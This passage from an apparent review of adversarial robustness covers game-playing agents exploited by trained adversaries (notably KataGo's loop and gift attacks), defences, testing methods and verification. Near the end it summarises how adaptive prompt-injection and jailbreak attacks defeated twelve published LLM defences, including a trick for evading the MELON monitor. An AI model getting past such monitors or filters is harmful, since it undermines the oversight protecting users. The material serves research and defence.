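In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. A player who always defects is guaranteed at least 1 per round.

The opponent, an ordinary learner, adjusted its weights after each 20-round episode to earn more reward, treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The shaper adjusted its weights only after every five episodes, to increase its total reward across all five. It also received a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. It could therefore learn which behaviour in early episodes led the opponent to play in ways that earned the shaper more reward in later ones, without reading the opponent's weights.

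After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both do very badly if neither does.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
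|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The prisoner's dilemma averages imply that the shaper defected against a cooperating opponent in at least 96 per cent of rounds. Learning from the shaper earned the opponent a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself by ignoring the shaper and always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly.

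Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper had won only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner a similar count of past moves, which was reset after each episode, and both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. So the shaper's advantage seems to depend on training over several of the opponent's updates. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, earning at least 3.95 per round against each.

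Shaping can also benefit both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller reward. Ordinary learners usually settled for hares and earned an average of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted stags and earned about 3.96.

The threat is narrower than one might infer from these scores. An opponent would need to supply much of the experience an agent learns from, over many updates, so an agent whose weights stay fixed after release is not exposed to this form of the attack. The experiment also used one small model that answered with a single letter and had no chance to reason in words. A larger model might detect that it was gaining almost nothing by cooperating, but a shaper that could talk could also make promises and excuse each defection.

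## Defences and how well they hold against new attacks

Developers can usually stop a particular attack once they have enough examples of it. It is much harder to stop an adaptive attack, which an opponent develops after the defences are in place. Let π be the original system, π′ the defended version, and A(π) the adversary trained against π. A defence resists the known attack if π′ beats A(π), and it resists an adaptive attack if π′ beats A(π′).

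A defence that works against a known attack can still fail against one designed to beat it. For example, Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner usually beat the old adversary but lost to a new one trained against it. Tests against such new attacks are the better guide to how a released system will perform, because an attacker can study the finished product before choosing a tactic.

### Three standards of robustness

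Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs against adaptive attacks. They judged the results by three standards, which they think also apply to other AI systems.

Human robustness means that the system does not make disastrous mistakes that a person would avoid. A program fails this standard if an all-knowing observer could pause the game at some point and hand the decision to a human of ordinary skill, who would consistently do substantially better. The observer picks the moment, so the human does not have to sense the danger in advance, but the human gets no hindsight. The better move must also be intentional. For example, some Go beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which could foil an attack by accident, but they would lose this protection as they improved.

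Training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the victim, while using no more computation per move than the victim does. With p = 0.1, for example, the adversary must win at least 90 per cent. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack shows only that the true figure is no higher than the computation used to train that adversary. At p = 0.5, the figure cannot exceed the computation used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half the games.

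Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve with more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with its improvement against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat a weak, strange opponent than to beat its own copy, it is poor at correcting its mistakes.

None of the three defended programs was human-robust, because they lost to attacks that an amateur can defend against almost every time. Several of the loop attacks fail if the defender captures the adversary's small inner group before the adversary captures the loop, and another fails if the defender does not fill the last liberty of their own group.

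### Training on positions from the attack

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. KataGo played some of its training games against itself from handwritten positions that contained loops, and its network learned from the results which groups were really safe. These games made up 0.08 per cent of the total at first and later a few tenths of a per cent, as Go players online found other kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged.

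The training worked well against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. Their new loop adversary won 65 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

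The gift attack exploits a different weakness and won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much computation as training the victim. The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays two stones where the adversary can capture them. This play relies on capturing a stone in return, which the rule prohibits. The adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that should have died.

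KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so it had the information it needed. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the training on loops probably did not create this weakness.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the loop adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger loops. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

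Training the new adversary, including the older adversaries it was built from, took 9 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The last stage alone took about 293 days on a single V100 chip, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo, so an attacker who already had the previous adversary could produce the new one with about 0.7 per cent of KataGo's computation.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, also learned to carry out these attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, reports that Pelrine made the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit, and that several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. One of the loop attacks beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits only after more than 20 failed attempts. The version with larger loops was easier for a person to carry out, and Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits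 on the third try.

Pelrine had beaten one KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games before the defence, so the added training seems to have made the attack considerably harder for humans. This is useful because few opponents will train an adversary of their own. The attack is still possible, however, and other players can copy it from published games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to train against attacks until no new ones could be found. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they trained the victim until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They repeated this for nine rounds. During its training, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary. The rest were self-play, which helped preserve its general skill.

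Using 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained with. It also remained resistant to earlier adversaries. But the final adversary, trained against the final victim, won 59 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. Training this adversary took 26 per cent as much computation as training the victim, a total that includes the preceding rounds of attack and defence.

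Every adversary in the series captured loops, which varied in size, location and the shape of the group inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the victim had to learn about them almost one by one.

The final adversary had the unusual advantage of having trained against every earlier version of the victim. To imitate an outsider, the researchers took an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack loops and trained it against the final victim alone. It still learned a loop attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the victim's training computation. At 4,096 visits, it won only about 4 per cent, and further training no longer helped.

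This is the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. The original adversary beat the undefended network even at 4,096 visits, while the fresh one did not beat the defended network when that network searched more deeply. But 512 visits is already enough for superhuman play, and a program run at that setting would be easy to exploit.

The defence also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go. The undefended network won 66 per cent of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits. A perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so Go itself does not require this trade-off, but a network of fixed size with limited training may have to give up some ordinary skill to become harder to exploit.

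The computation required limits how far developers can take this approach. Finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster attack methods, so that a victim can train against many more adversaries, or for ways to help the victim learn more from each one.

### Changing the network's design

Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

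The transformer played at roughly the level of the best human professionals at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professional players. The original loop adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting.

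This result is less informative about how much computation an attack needs. The adversary's full training used more than four times as much computation as the transformer's, which took only 563 V100 days. The additional training alone took about 409 V100 days, nearly three quarters of the transformer's total. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

There was already some reason to doubt that long-distance communication was the whole problem. Wu explains in an All Things Go podcast interview, which Go Magic adapted as an article, that KataGo's convolutional networks also have a mechanism for gathering information from the whole board within a single layer. This mechanism made them much stronger at Go but did not prevent their errors on loops. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of looped positions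 better than a similarly sized convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers released a new transformer-based network design in 2026. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei's announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights at the same search settings. Ordinary analysis could improve in these ways without much change in how the program handles an opponent trained to exploit loops of stones.

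In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of looped positions that it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because handwritten examples can never cover every combination of circumstances. A loop may have a large eye, a small eye or none. It may share liberties with several other groups, and which group survives may depend on a ko, a repeating capture that the superko rule restricts. The network can still misjudge a large enough loop with an unusual combination of these features.

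The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger convolutional design that KataGo introduced that month. They therefore measured their 56 per cent win rate at 65,536 visits against an older program, and a newer one could be more or less vulnerable.

### Looking further ahead

Extra search can make an existing program more robust without retraining it, though how much it helps depends on the attack. If the search reaches a position where the trap is obvious, the program can choose another move.

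| Victim | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | Original loop attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New loop attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loops | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% at 512 | About 4% at 4,096 |

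The gift attack also becomes less effective as search increases, probably because a search has to look only a few moves ahead to find the trap. In one game on the team's website, KataGo offered the fatal gift at move 344, and the adversary's group was safe by move 347. A loop can remain in danger for much longer before the network detects the threat.

Search therefore defends well against some attacks but only partly against others, even with much more computation. Increasing search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits multiplies the computation per move by 16, but the adversary that built larger loops still won more than half its games. None of the defended programs met Tseng and colleagues' standard for inference-compute robustness against the strongest adversaries, though some did against weaker ones.

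### Training with a population of opponents

A system that trains only against its latest copy encounters a narrow range of play. Population methods keep many policies and train the system against them. The simplest version saves earlier copies of the system and picks opponents from them at random. Prioritised sampling more often picks opponents that currently beat the system, so the system spends more time on its weaknesses.

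DeepMind's AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, used a more elaborate population called a league. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes its three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and everyone else in the league, including saved copies. Main exploiters train specifically to beat the main agents, much as an adversary trains against KataGo. League exploiters look for weaknesses across the whole population. When an exploiter finds a successful tactic, the main agents face it in training and can learn to counter it.

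Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose practice opponents by calculating an equilibrium among the policies found so far. The method works in a loop:

1. Play every policy in the current pool against the opposing policies and record the results.
2. Find an equilibrium for the smaller game in which each player may choose only from the pool.
3. Train a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
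4. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat until a best response gains nothing.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pool might start with a strategy that always plays rock. The best response is paper. In a game limited to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No strategy can beat that mixture on average, so the process ends.

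With exact best responses, PSRO eventually finds an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, though the pool of policies may become enormous. In large games, researchers have to train approximate best responses, which may miss the same unusual tactics that self-play misses. A PSRO run on Go might need many adversaries, and judging by the cyclic attack, each could take thousands of GPU-days to train.

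Regularised equilibrium learning uses penalties like those that damp cycles in Ataraxos's self-play. DeepMind's DeepNash penalised the policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Once learning settled, the resulting policy became the new reference and the process repeated. Tseng and colleagues think that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find something like the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness, but they did not test either on Go.

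Penalties that keep play varied can also discourage rare tactics. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) studies a simple fighting game in which one special attack requires holding a button for 15 consecutive decisions and then releasing it with the right direction. A player acting at random has about a 0.001 per cent chance of producing this sequence. The trained agents almost never used the attack, and one that briefly learned it soon stopped using it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that pushing a policy towards more random choices may make long, precise sequences harder to learn. A system that never meets such a sequence in training also has little chance to learn to counter it.

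### What fighting games show about these methods

In experiments that first appeared in 2024, before the thesis, Ding compared several training methods on Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. One agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent, and Ding used it as the starting point for the population methods. Ding then trained a new exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each method. The table gives separate results for agents on the left and right of the screen.

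| Training method | Training steps, left side | Best Elo, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent against the built-in opponent | Not listed | Not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning independently | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Random opponents from earlier training | 262 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
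| League | 647 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

Ding concludes that training against other learning agents makes a policy more robust than single-agent training does. The results mostly support this, but the improvement is small and the measurements varied by up to five percentage points between training runs. An agent playing an equilibrium strategy would hold an equally placed opponent to about 50 per cent, but every trained exploiter did far better.

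League training improved Elo much more clearly than it improved resistance to a new exploiter. On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independently trained agent and had used 14 times as many training steps, but the exploiter still won 94 per cent of the time against it, compared with 96 per cent against the independently trained agent. On the right side, the exploiter won more often against the league agent than against the independently trained one.

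The league worked as intended against its own exploiters. At one stage of training, the main exploiter beat all the saved copies of the main agent with high probability, but the current main agent had learned to beat the exploiter. A newly trained exploiter then found a way to beat the final agent, as new adversaries did in Go.

Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, by staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments, although the agents did defend against some attacks. Ding gives no win rates for these games, so it is unclear which training method was most vulnerable to people. The agents were well short of superhuman, since the game's built-in opponent beat many of them.

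McDonald and colleagues also found, in a simpler game, that ordinary skill did not guarantee low exploitability. They compared two versions of a standard learning method in self-play, a population method with prioritised sampling, and EMAgnet, a regularised method that pulls the network's weights towards a running average of their earlier values. They trained five agents with each method, then trained three best responses against each agent.

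The population method did better than all the others in direct play, but its exploitability did not differ significantly from that of the two self-play versions. EMAgnet also beat both versions in direct play, but the trained opponents exploited it most consistently. McDonald and colleagues tuned the methods only roughly, so these results are weak evidence about which method is best, but better evidence that a tournament between trained agents can be a misleading measure of the agents' robustness.

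Standing still helped opponents less than it first appears. As the agents improved, they attacked less, and an opponent that stood still could often reach the time limit. A timeout counts as a draw, so the opponent avoided losing but gained no advantage over the agent.

### Updating the victim while it is in use

Most of these attacks rely on a victim that does not learn from its games, so the adversary can repeat a promising tactic for thousands of games. People can exploit this too. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of agents that play competitive Pokémon, strong human players learned to beat the best agent after enough successive games.

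An updating defence would record the system's games, look for repeated losses or signs of probing, and train the system on the suspicious cases. The developer would then test the new version against both the attack and ordinary opponents before deploying it. Tseng and colleagues suggest researching this approach, and KataGo's training is a slow version of it. Adding examples of one loop attack to that training reduced the attacker's win rate from 65 to 3 per cent within about three months.

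Regularly updating a system is not enough if the updates don't address the attack. While training the adversary that beat the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly replaced its opponent with KataGo's newest version. The adversary kept its advantage for months and lost it only after Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training.

A system can also adapt without changing its weights. Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a poker program that uses its record of earlier hands to adjust to an opponent. They trained it against strong players, deliberately flawed ones and saved versions of itself to teach it when to respond differently. However, they designed it to win more from weak opponents, not to resist an attack.

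Faster updates would give an attacker less time to use a weakness, but they would also make baiting easier, as in the poker examples. Limiting how far a single update can change the policy reduces this danger but also slows the response to real attacks.

### Whether greater capability brings robustness

More capable systems may be harder to exploit, but the reasons for expecting this, though each has some support, are not reliable enough to guarantee it. Training for better performance should remove damaging weaknesses, better generalisation should help with unfamiliar tactics, and a capable system should be able to compute for longer when it is in danger. Any remaining weaknesses should then be too difficult for most attackers to find.

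Training for strength removes some weaknesses. Solly became harder to exploit as its self-play continued, and KataGo's search protects it from the pass attack. But training is unlikely to remove a weakness that rarely hurts the system's results. A stronger system can even be less robust. In ordinary games, the undefended KataGo network beat the version produced by the nine rounds of attack and defence, but the defended network resisted loop attacks better when it had enough search.

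The Pokémon agents are also strong but not robust. The best one won matches against a player who had qualified for the game's world championships. In separate tests, exploiters won about 100 per cent of matches against the strongest agent from each of four training set-ups. The exploiters started from a policy that imitated human play and needed only 3 million further training steps.

Better generalisation would be a more direct remedy. A person can learn from a few examples that loops are dangerous, and still recognise the danger when the shape changes. KataGo and the nine-round victim trained on many examples but still failed on new versions of these loops. This is strong evidence that superhuman skill in Go does not always bring a human-like understanding of every important concept.

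The evidence from KataGo is weaker for systems that learn in other ways. A language model can read an explanation of a tactic, whereas KataGo has to learn from positions and results. Newer language models mostly did better against false claims in the simulated market, but the most resistant one still accepted forged board papers in the newsroom. More capable systems may resist many familiar deceptions but still be fooled by one that a person has adapted to them.

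More search helps when it exposes the system's mistake. It nearly eliminated the new adversary's wins against the victim trained over nine rounds, but KataGo's May 2024 network still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits. Extra search is of limited use if the system applies the same faulty judgement at the end of every line it searches.

Attacks have required somewhat more compute as KataGo has improved. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original adversary took about 2,200 V100 days to train, and the one that beat the May 2024 network took about 3,700 in total. KataGo's own total training compute nearly doubled over the same period. However, an attacker who could reuse an earlier adversary needed fewer than 300 additional V100 days. Defenders can also reuse earlier work. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute compared with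 finding it. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, provided that the program learns to generalise from them.

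## Testing for robustness: what a clean result shows

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that the system withstood that attack. A robustness claim concerns the worst case over all the opponents that the threat model allows. Each test measures the failure rate against one opponent, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, just as a trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If the measured failure rate is 90 per cent, the worst-case rate is at least that high, but a measured rate of zero leaves open any worst-case rate up to 100 per cent.

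### Fifty games without a loss

Wang and colleagues tested their original cyclic adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on looped positions. KataGo used 32 visits per move and won all 50 games. If the adversary's true chance of winning each game is w, its chance of losing all 50 is (1 − w)⁵⁰. This equals 5 per cent when

w = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

An adversary that could win more than 5.8 per cent of such games would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of losing them all. Statisticians call 5.8 per cent the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the adversary's win rate. After n games without a loss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 300 games would lower it to 1 per cent and 3,000 games to 0.1 per cent.

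The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days against defended networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same May 2023 network, although KataGo was now searching much more deeply, at 4,096 visits. When KataGo searched at 100,000 visits, the adversary still won 17.5 per cent of 40 games.

The 5.8 per cent bound was correct, but it applied only to the original adversary. Playing 50,000 games instead of 50 would have tightened the bound, but it still would not have applied to the retrained adversary. Tseng and colleagues later found that further training raised an adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo network from zero to 92 per cent.

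A clean result is still some evidence of robustness if the attacker tried hard. Wang and colleagues found that their attack needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against the defended network than against undefended ones. To judge a clean result, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see, how much computation or time they used, and whether they developed the attack against the final version of the system.

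The same arithmetic applies to matches against people. Pim Niemeijer won one of 20 games against Ataraxos, which is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 22 per cent. That figure assumes that his chance of winning stays constant, but a person who discovers a weakness in the twentieth game may win most of the next twenty.

### Failures too rare for random tests

Random testing can miss rare failures even when nobody is trying to cause them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars are therefore worth selling only if they cause fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to test them for about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that they meet this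 standard.

Their experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling, starting from randomly chosen poses. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would therefore need about 330,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fall, which is more than the number of episodes used in training.

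Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by using a failure predictor, a network that estimates how likely the system is to fail from a given starting condition. The finished robot fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the predictor on failures from earlier in the robot's training, when it fell more often. They then drew a large batch of starting poses, ran the robot only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

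The predictor found a fall after a median of 33 attempts instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 attempts instead of 1,000. When the researchers compared the two methods agent by agent, they found a median reduction in attempts of 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving.

A tester who deliberately chooses difficult cases will see far more failures than users would. To recover the true failure rate, Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure by

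(how often the case arises in use) / (how often it arises in the test).

For example, if difficult poses make up 1 per cent of normal use and half of the test, each fall from one of them counts as a fiftieth of a fall. With this correction, it took about 15,000 attempts to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

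The method assumes that a finished system fails in mostly the same situations as earlier, weaker versions. This assumption held in these two simulations but would be unsafe in Go, where tactics that beat early KataGo networks worked poorly against later ones. Uesato and colleagues also drew every starting condition from the range used in training. Their search could therefore find neglected cases within that range, but not failures caused by an opponent who creates situations outside it or keeps responding to the system's actions.

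### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for a whole sequence of events that leads to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They treated the search as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the learner controls chance events in a simulator and earns reward for making the system fail. Its total reward is, in simplified form,

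Σ log p(xₜ) + R if the aircraft nearly collide,

Σ log p(xₜ) − d if they do not.

Here xₜ is what the pilots do at step t, and p(xₜ) is how likely they are to do it in ordinary flight, according to a model based on radar records. R is a bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Subtracting d lets the learner detect when it is getting close to a failure, before it has caused one.

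The probability term favours plausible failures. Any car can be hit if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. A search that ignored probability would keep returning cases like this, from which a designer learns little.

Lee and colleagues counted aircraft as nearly colliding when they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and 100 between three, and found near-collisions in 18 and 25 of them, respectively. These are not accident rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the researchers then searched for the worst plausible outcome.

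Several of the near-collisions depended on extremely unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring against an instruction before obeying it. Others exposed a design flaw. Aircraft agreed in pairs on which should climb and which should descend, so with three aircraft, all of them could receive conflicting messages and hold the same climb rate. The development team already knew about this flaw and was working on it.

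In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no near-collision was possible or the search had missed one. The probability term creates another gap when the opponent is hostile, because it steers the search away from behaviour that is rare among ordinary pilots but that an attacker can choose every time. A tester could drop the term, but would then have to separate the system's mistakes from collisions that no system could have prevented.

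### Human red teams and challenges

A red team is a group of people a developer authorises to attack a system as a real opponent would. People can reason about how a defence works, which makes them especially effective against language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with an online competition of more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

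A clean result from this automated search would therefore provide only moderate reassurance. Suppose the search breaks 69 per cent of the systems that someone could break, and that half of all systems are breakable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is breakable despite passing the test is

(0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.24.

If 90 per cent of systems are breakable, the figure is 74 per cent. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 69 per cent comes from a selected set of cases. But it shows why the same clean result should reassure us less in a field where nearly every earlier system has failed.

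In Go, automated search did better than people. A trained adversary was the first to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of loops. A person can play only so many games, and strong players tend to look for good moves rather than strange ones. The best tester seems to depend on whether finding the weakness requires understanding the defence or making an enormous number of attempts.

Open challenges bring in more people, and prizes give them a reason to persist. When nobody wins, the result is hard to interpret because the organisers may not know how many skilled people took part or how long they tried. Someone who could earn more by using an exploit than by reporting it also has little reason to claim the prize. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers exactly how a defence works, so that a clean result can't be explained by their not knowing this.

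### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search that took no account of the defence.

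The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model writes malicious messages, the program scores how close each came to succeeding, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. In another, reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights of the model that writes the attacks.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to or rearranging the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
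| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had made the defences look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

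Attacks on MELON show how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the material probably contains an instruction to do so, and MELON raises an alarm. An attack designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the attacking program a description of MELON, it began adding a sentence that told any system that was only summarising to ignore the instruction. The agent then acted differently in the two runs, so MELON raised no alarm, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

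These experiments refute the claims of near-perfect protection, but they do not show how often the defences would fail in everyday use. Nasr and colleagues had ample computing power, and when they tested filters, their program received the suspicion score for each attempt. Many real attackers have neither advantage. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, and PIGuard's lower figure suggests that some filters are harder to evade than others. However, the figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because they were not all tested in the same way.

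They conclude that an experiment cannot prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also checked every successful attack by hand, because the language models often used to judge such tests can be fooled.

### Why evaluation may be getting harder

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and measure as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. In a typical older experiment, an attacker could change each pixel of a picture by at most 8 on a scale of 255 and succeeded if the program then named the wrong object. Researchers disagreed about how realistic this test was, but they could all run it, and the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

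A person attacking a language model can write almost anything, so these attacks have no comparable limit. Success is also harder to recognise. Researchers commonly ask another language model whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly by making the same mistakes. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so testers also have to measure how useful the model remains.

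It can also be impossible to repeat a test. Companies often update a model without announcing it, so a second team may be testing a different system under the same name. If an attack no longer works, the team may not be able to tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or just blocked that particular message.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers have finally begun to study real security problems, which were always this messy. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but think worst-case security has barely improved, and they warn that poor evaluations make progress hard to see. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower, precisely defined problems.

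Go is precisely defined, since the legal moves are fixed and everyone agrees who won. None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested in Go withstood new attacks, so vague definitions cannot be the only obstacle to robustness. But this precision did let them show that the defences had failed and measure how much computation each attack took. Tests of shop and market agents gain some of the same precision by measuring the money lost.

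### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A verification program takes a precise statement about a network and either proves that it holds for every input in a given range, finds an input for which it is false, or runs out of time.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which tells an aircraft to turn left or right rather than climb or descend. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together fit into 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are a strong or weak turn to either side and no turn.

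Simulating 1.5 million encounters could not rule out errors between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that can, because of how these networks calculate. Each of a network's 300 internal units computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs zero if z is negative and z otherwise. Once each unit is assigned to one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check for violations. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try, but the program can rule out huge numbers of them together by calculating the range of values each unit can take.

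Researchers checked ten properties, some of them on dozens of networks. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. With each network counted separately, the program proved 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The engineers decided that 35 of the counterexamples were acceptable behaviour. The other showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and they planned to retrain the network to correct it. The program used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs carried a small risk of error.

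The same program can issue a certificate for bounded changes to a network's input. If x is a list of sensor readings and δ is the permitted error, the certificate states that the network gives the same advice for every x′ with

maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ.

In a test of five sets of readings, the program proved for three of them that errors of up to 0.1 would not change the advice. For another set, it proved the same for errors of up to 0.025, but found errors within 0.05 that did change the advice. Such a proof is useful against a slightly faulty sensor or an attacker who can alter a reading by a small amount.

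However, an intruder that turns towards the aircraft can change the true readings by far more than δ over several seconds. Following each new piece of advice also moves the aircraft, which changes the next readings. A network can satisfy every property checked on single inputs and still give a series of advice that ends in a collision.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore combines network verification with a model of how the aircraft move. This method verified the safety of two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that, for the ACAS Xu networks themselves, there was still no proof that a collision was impossible from every starting position.

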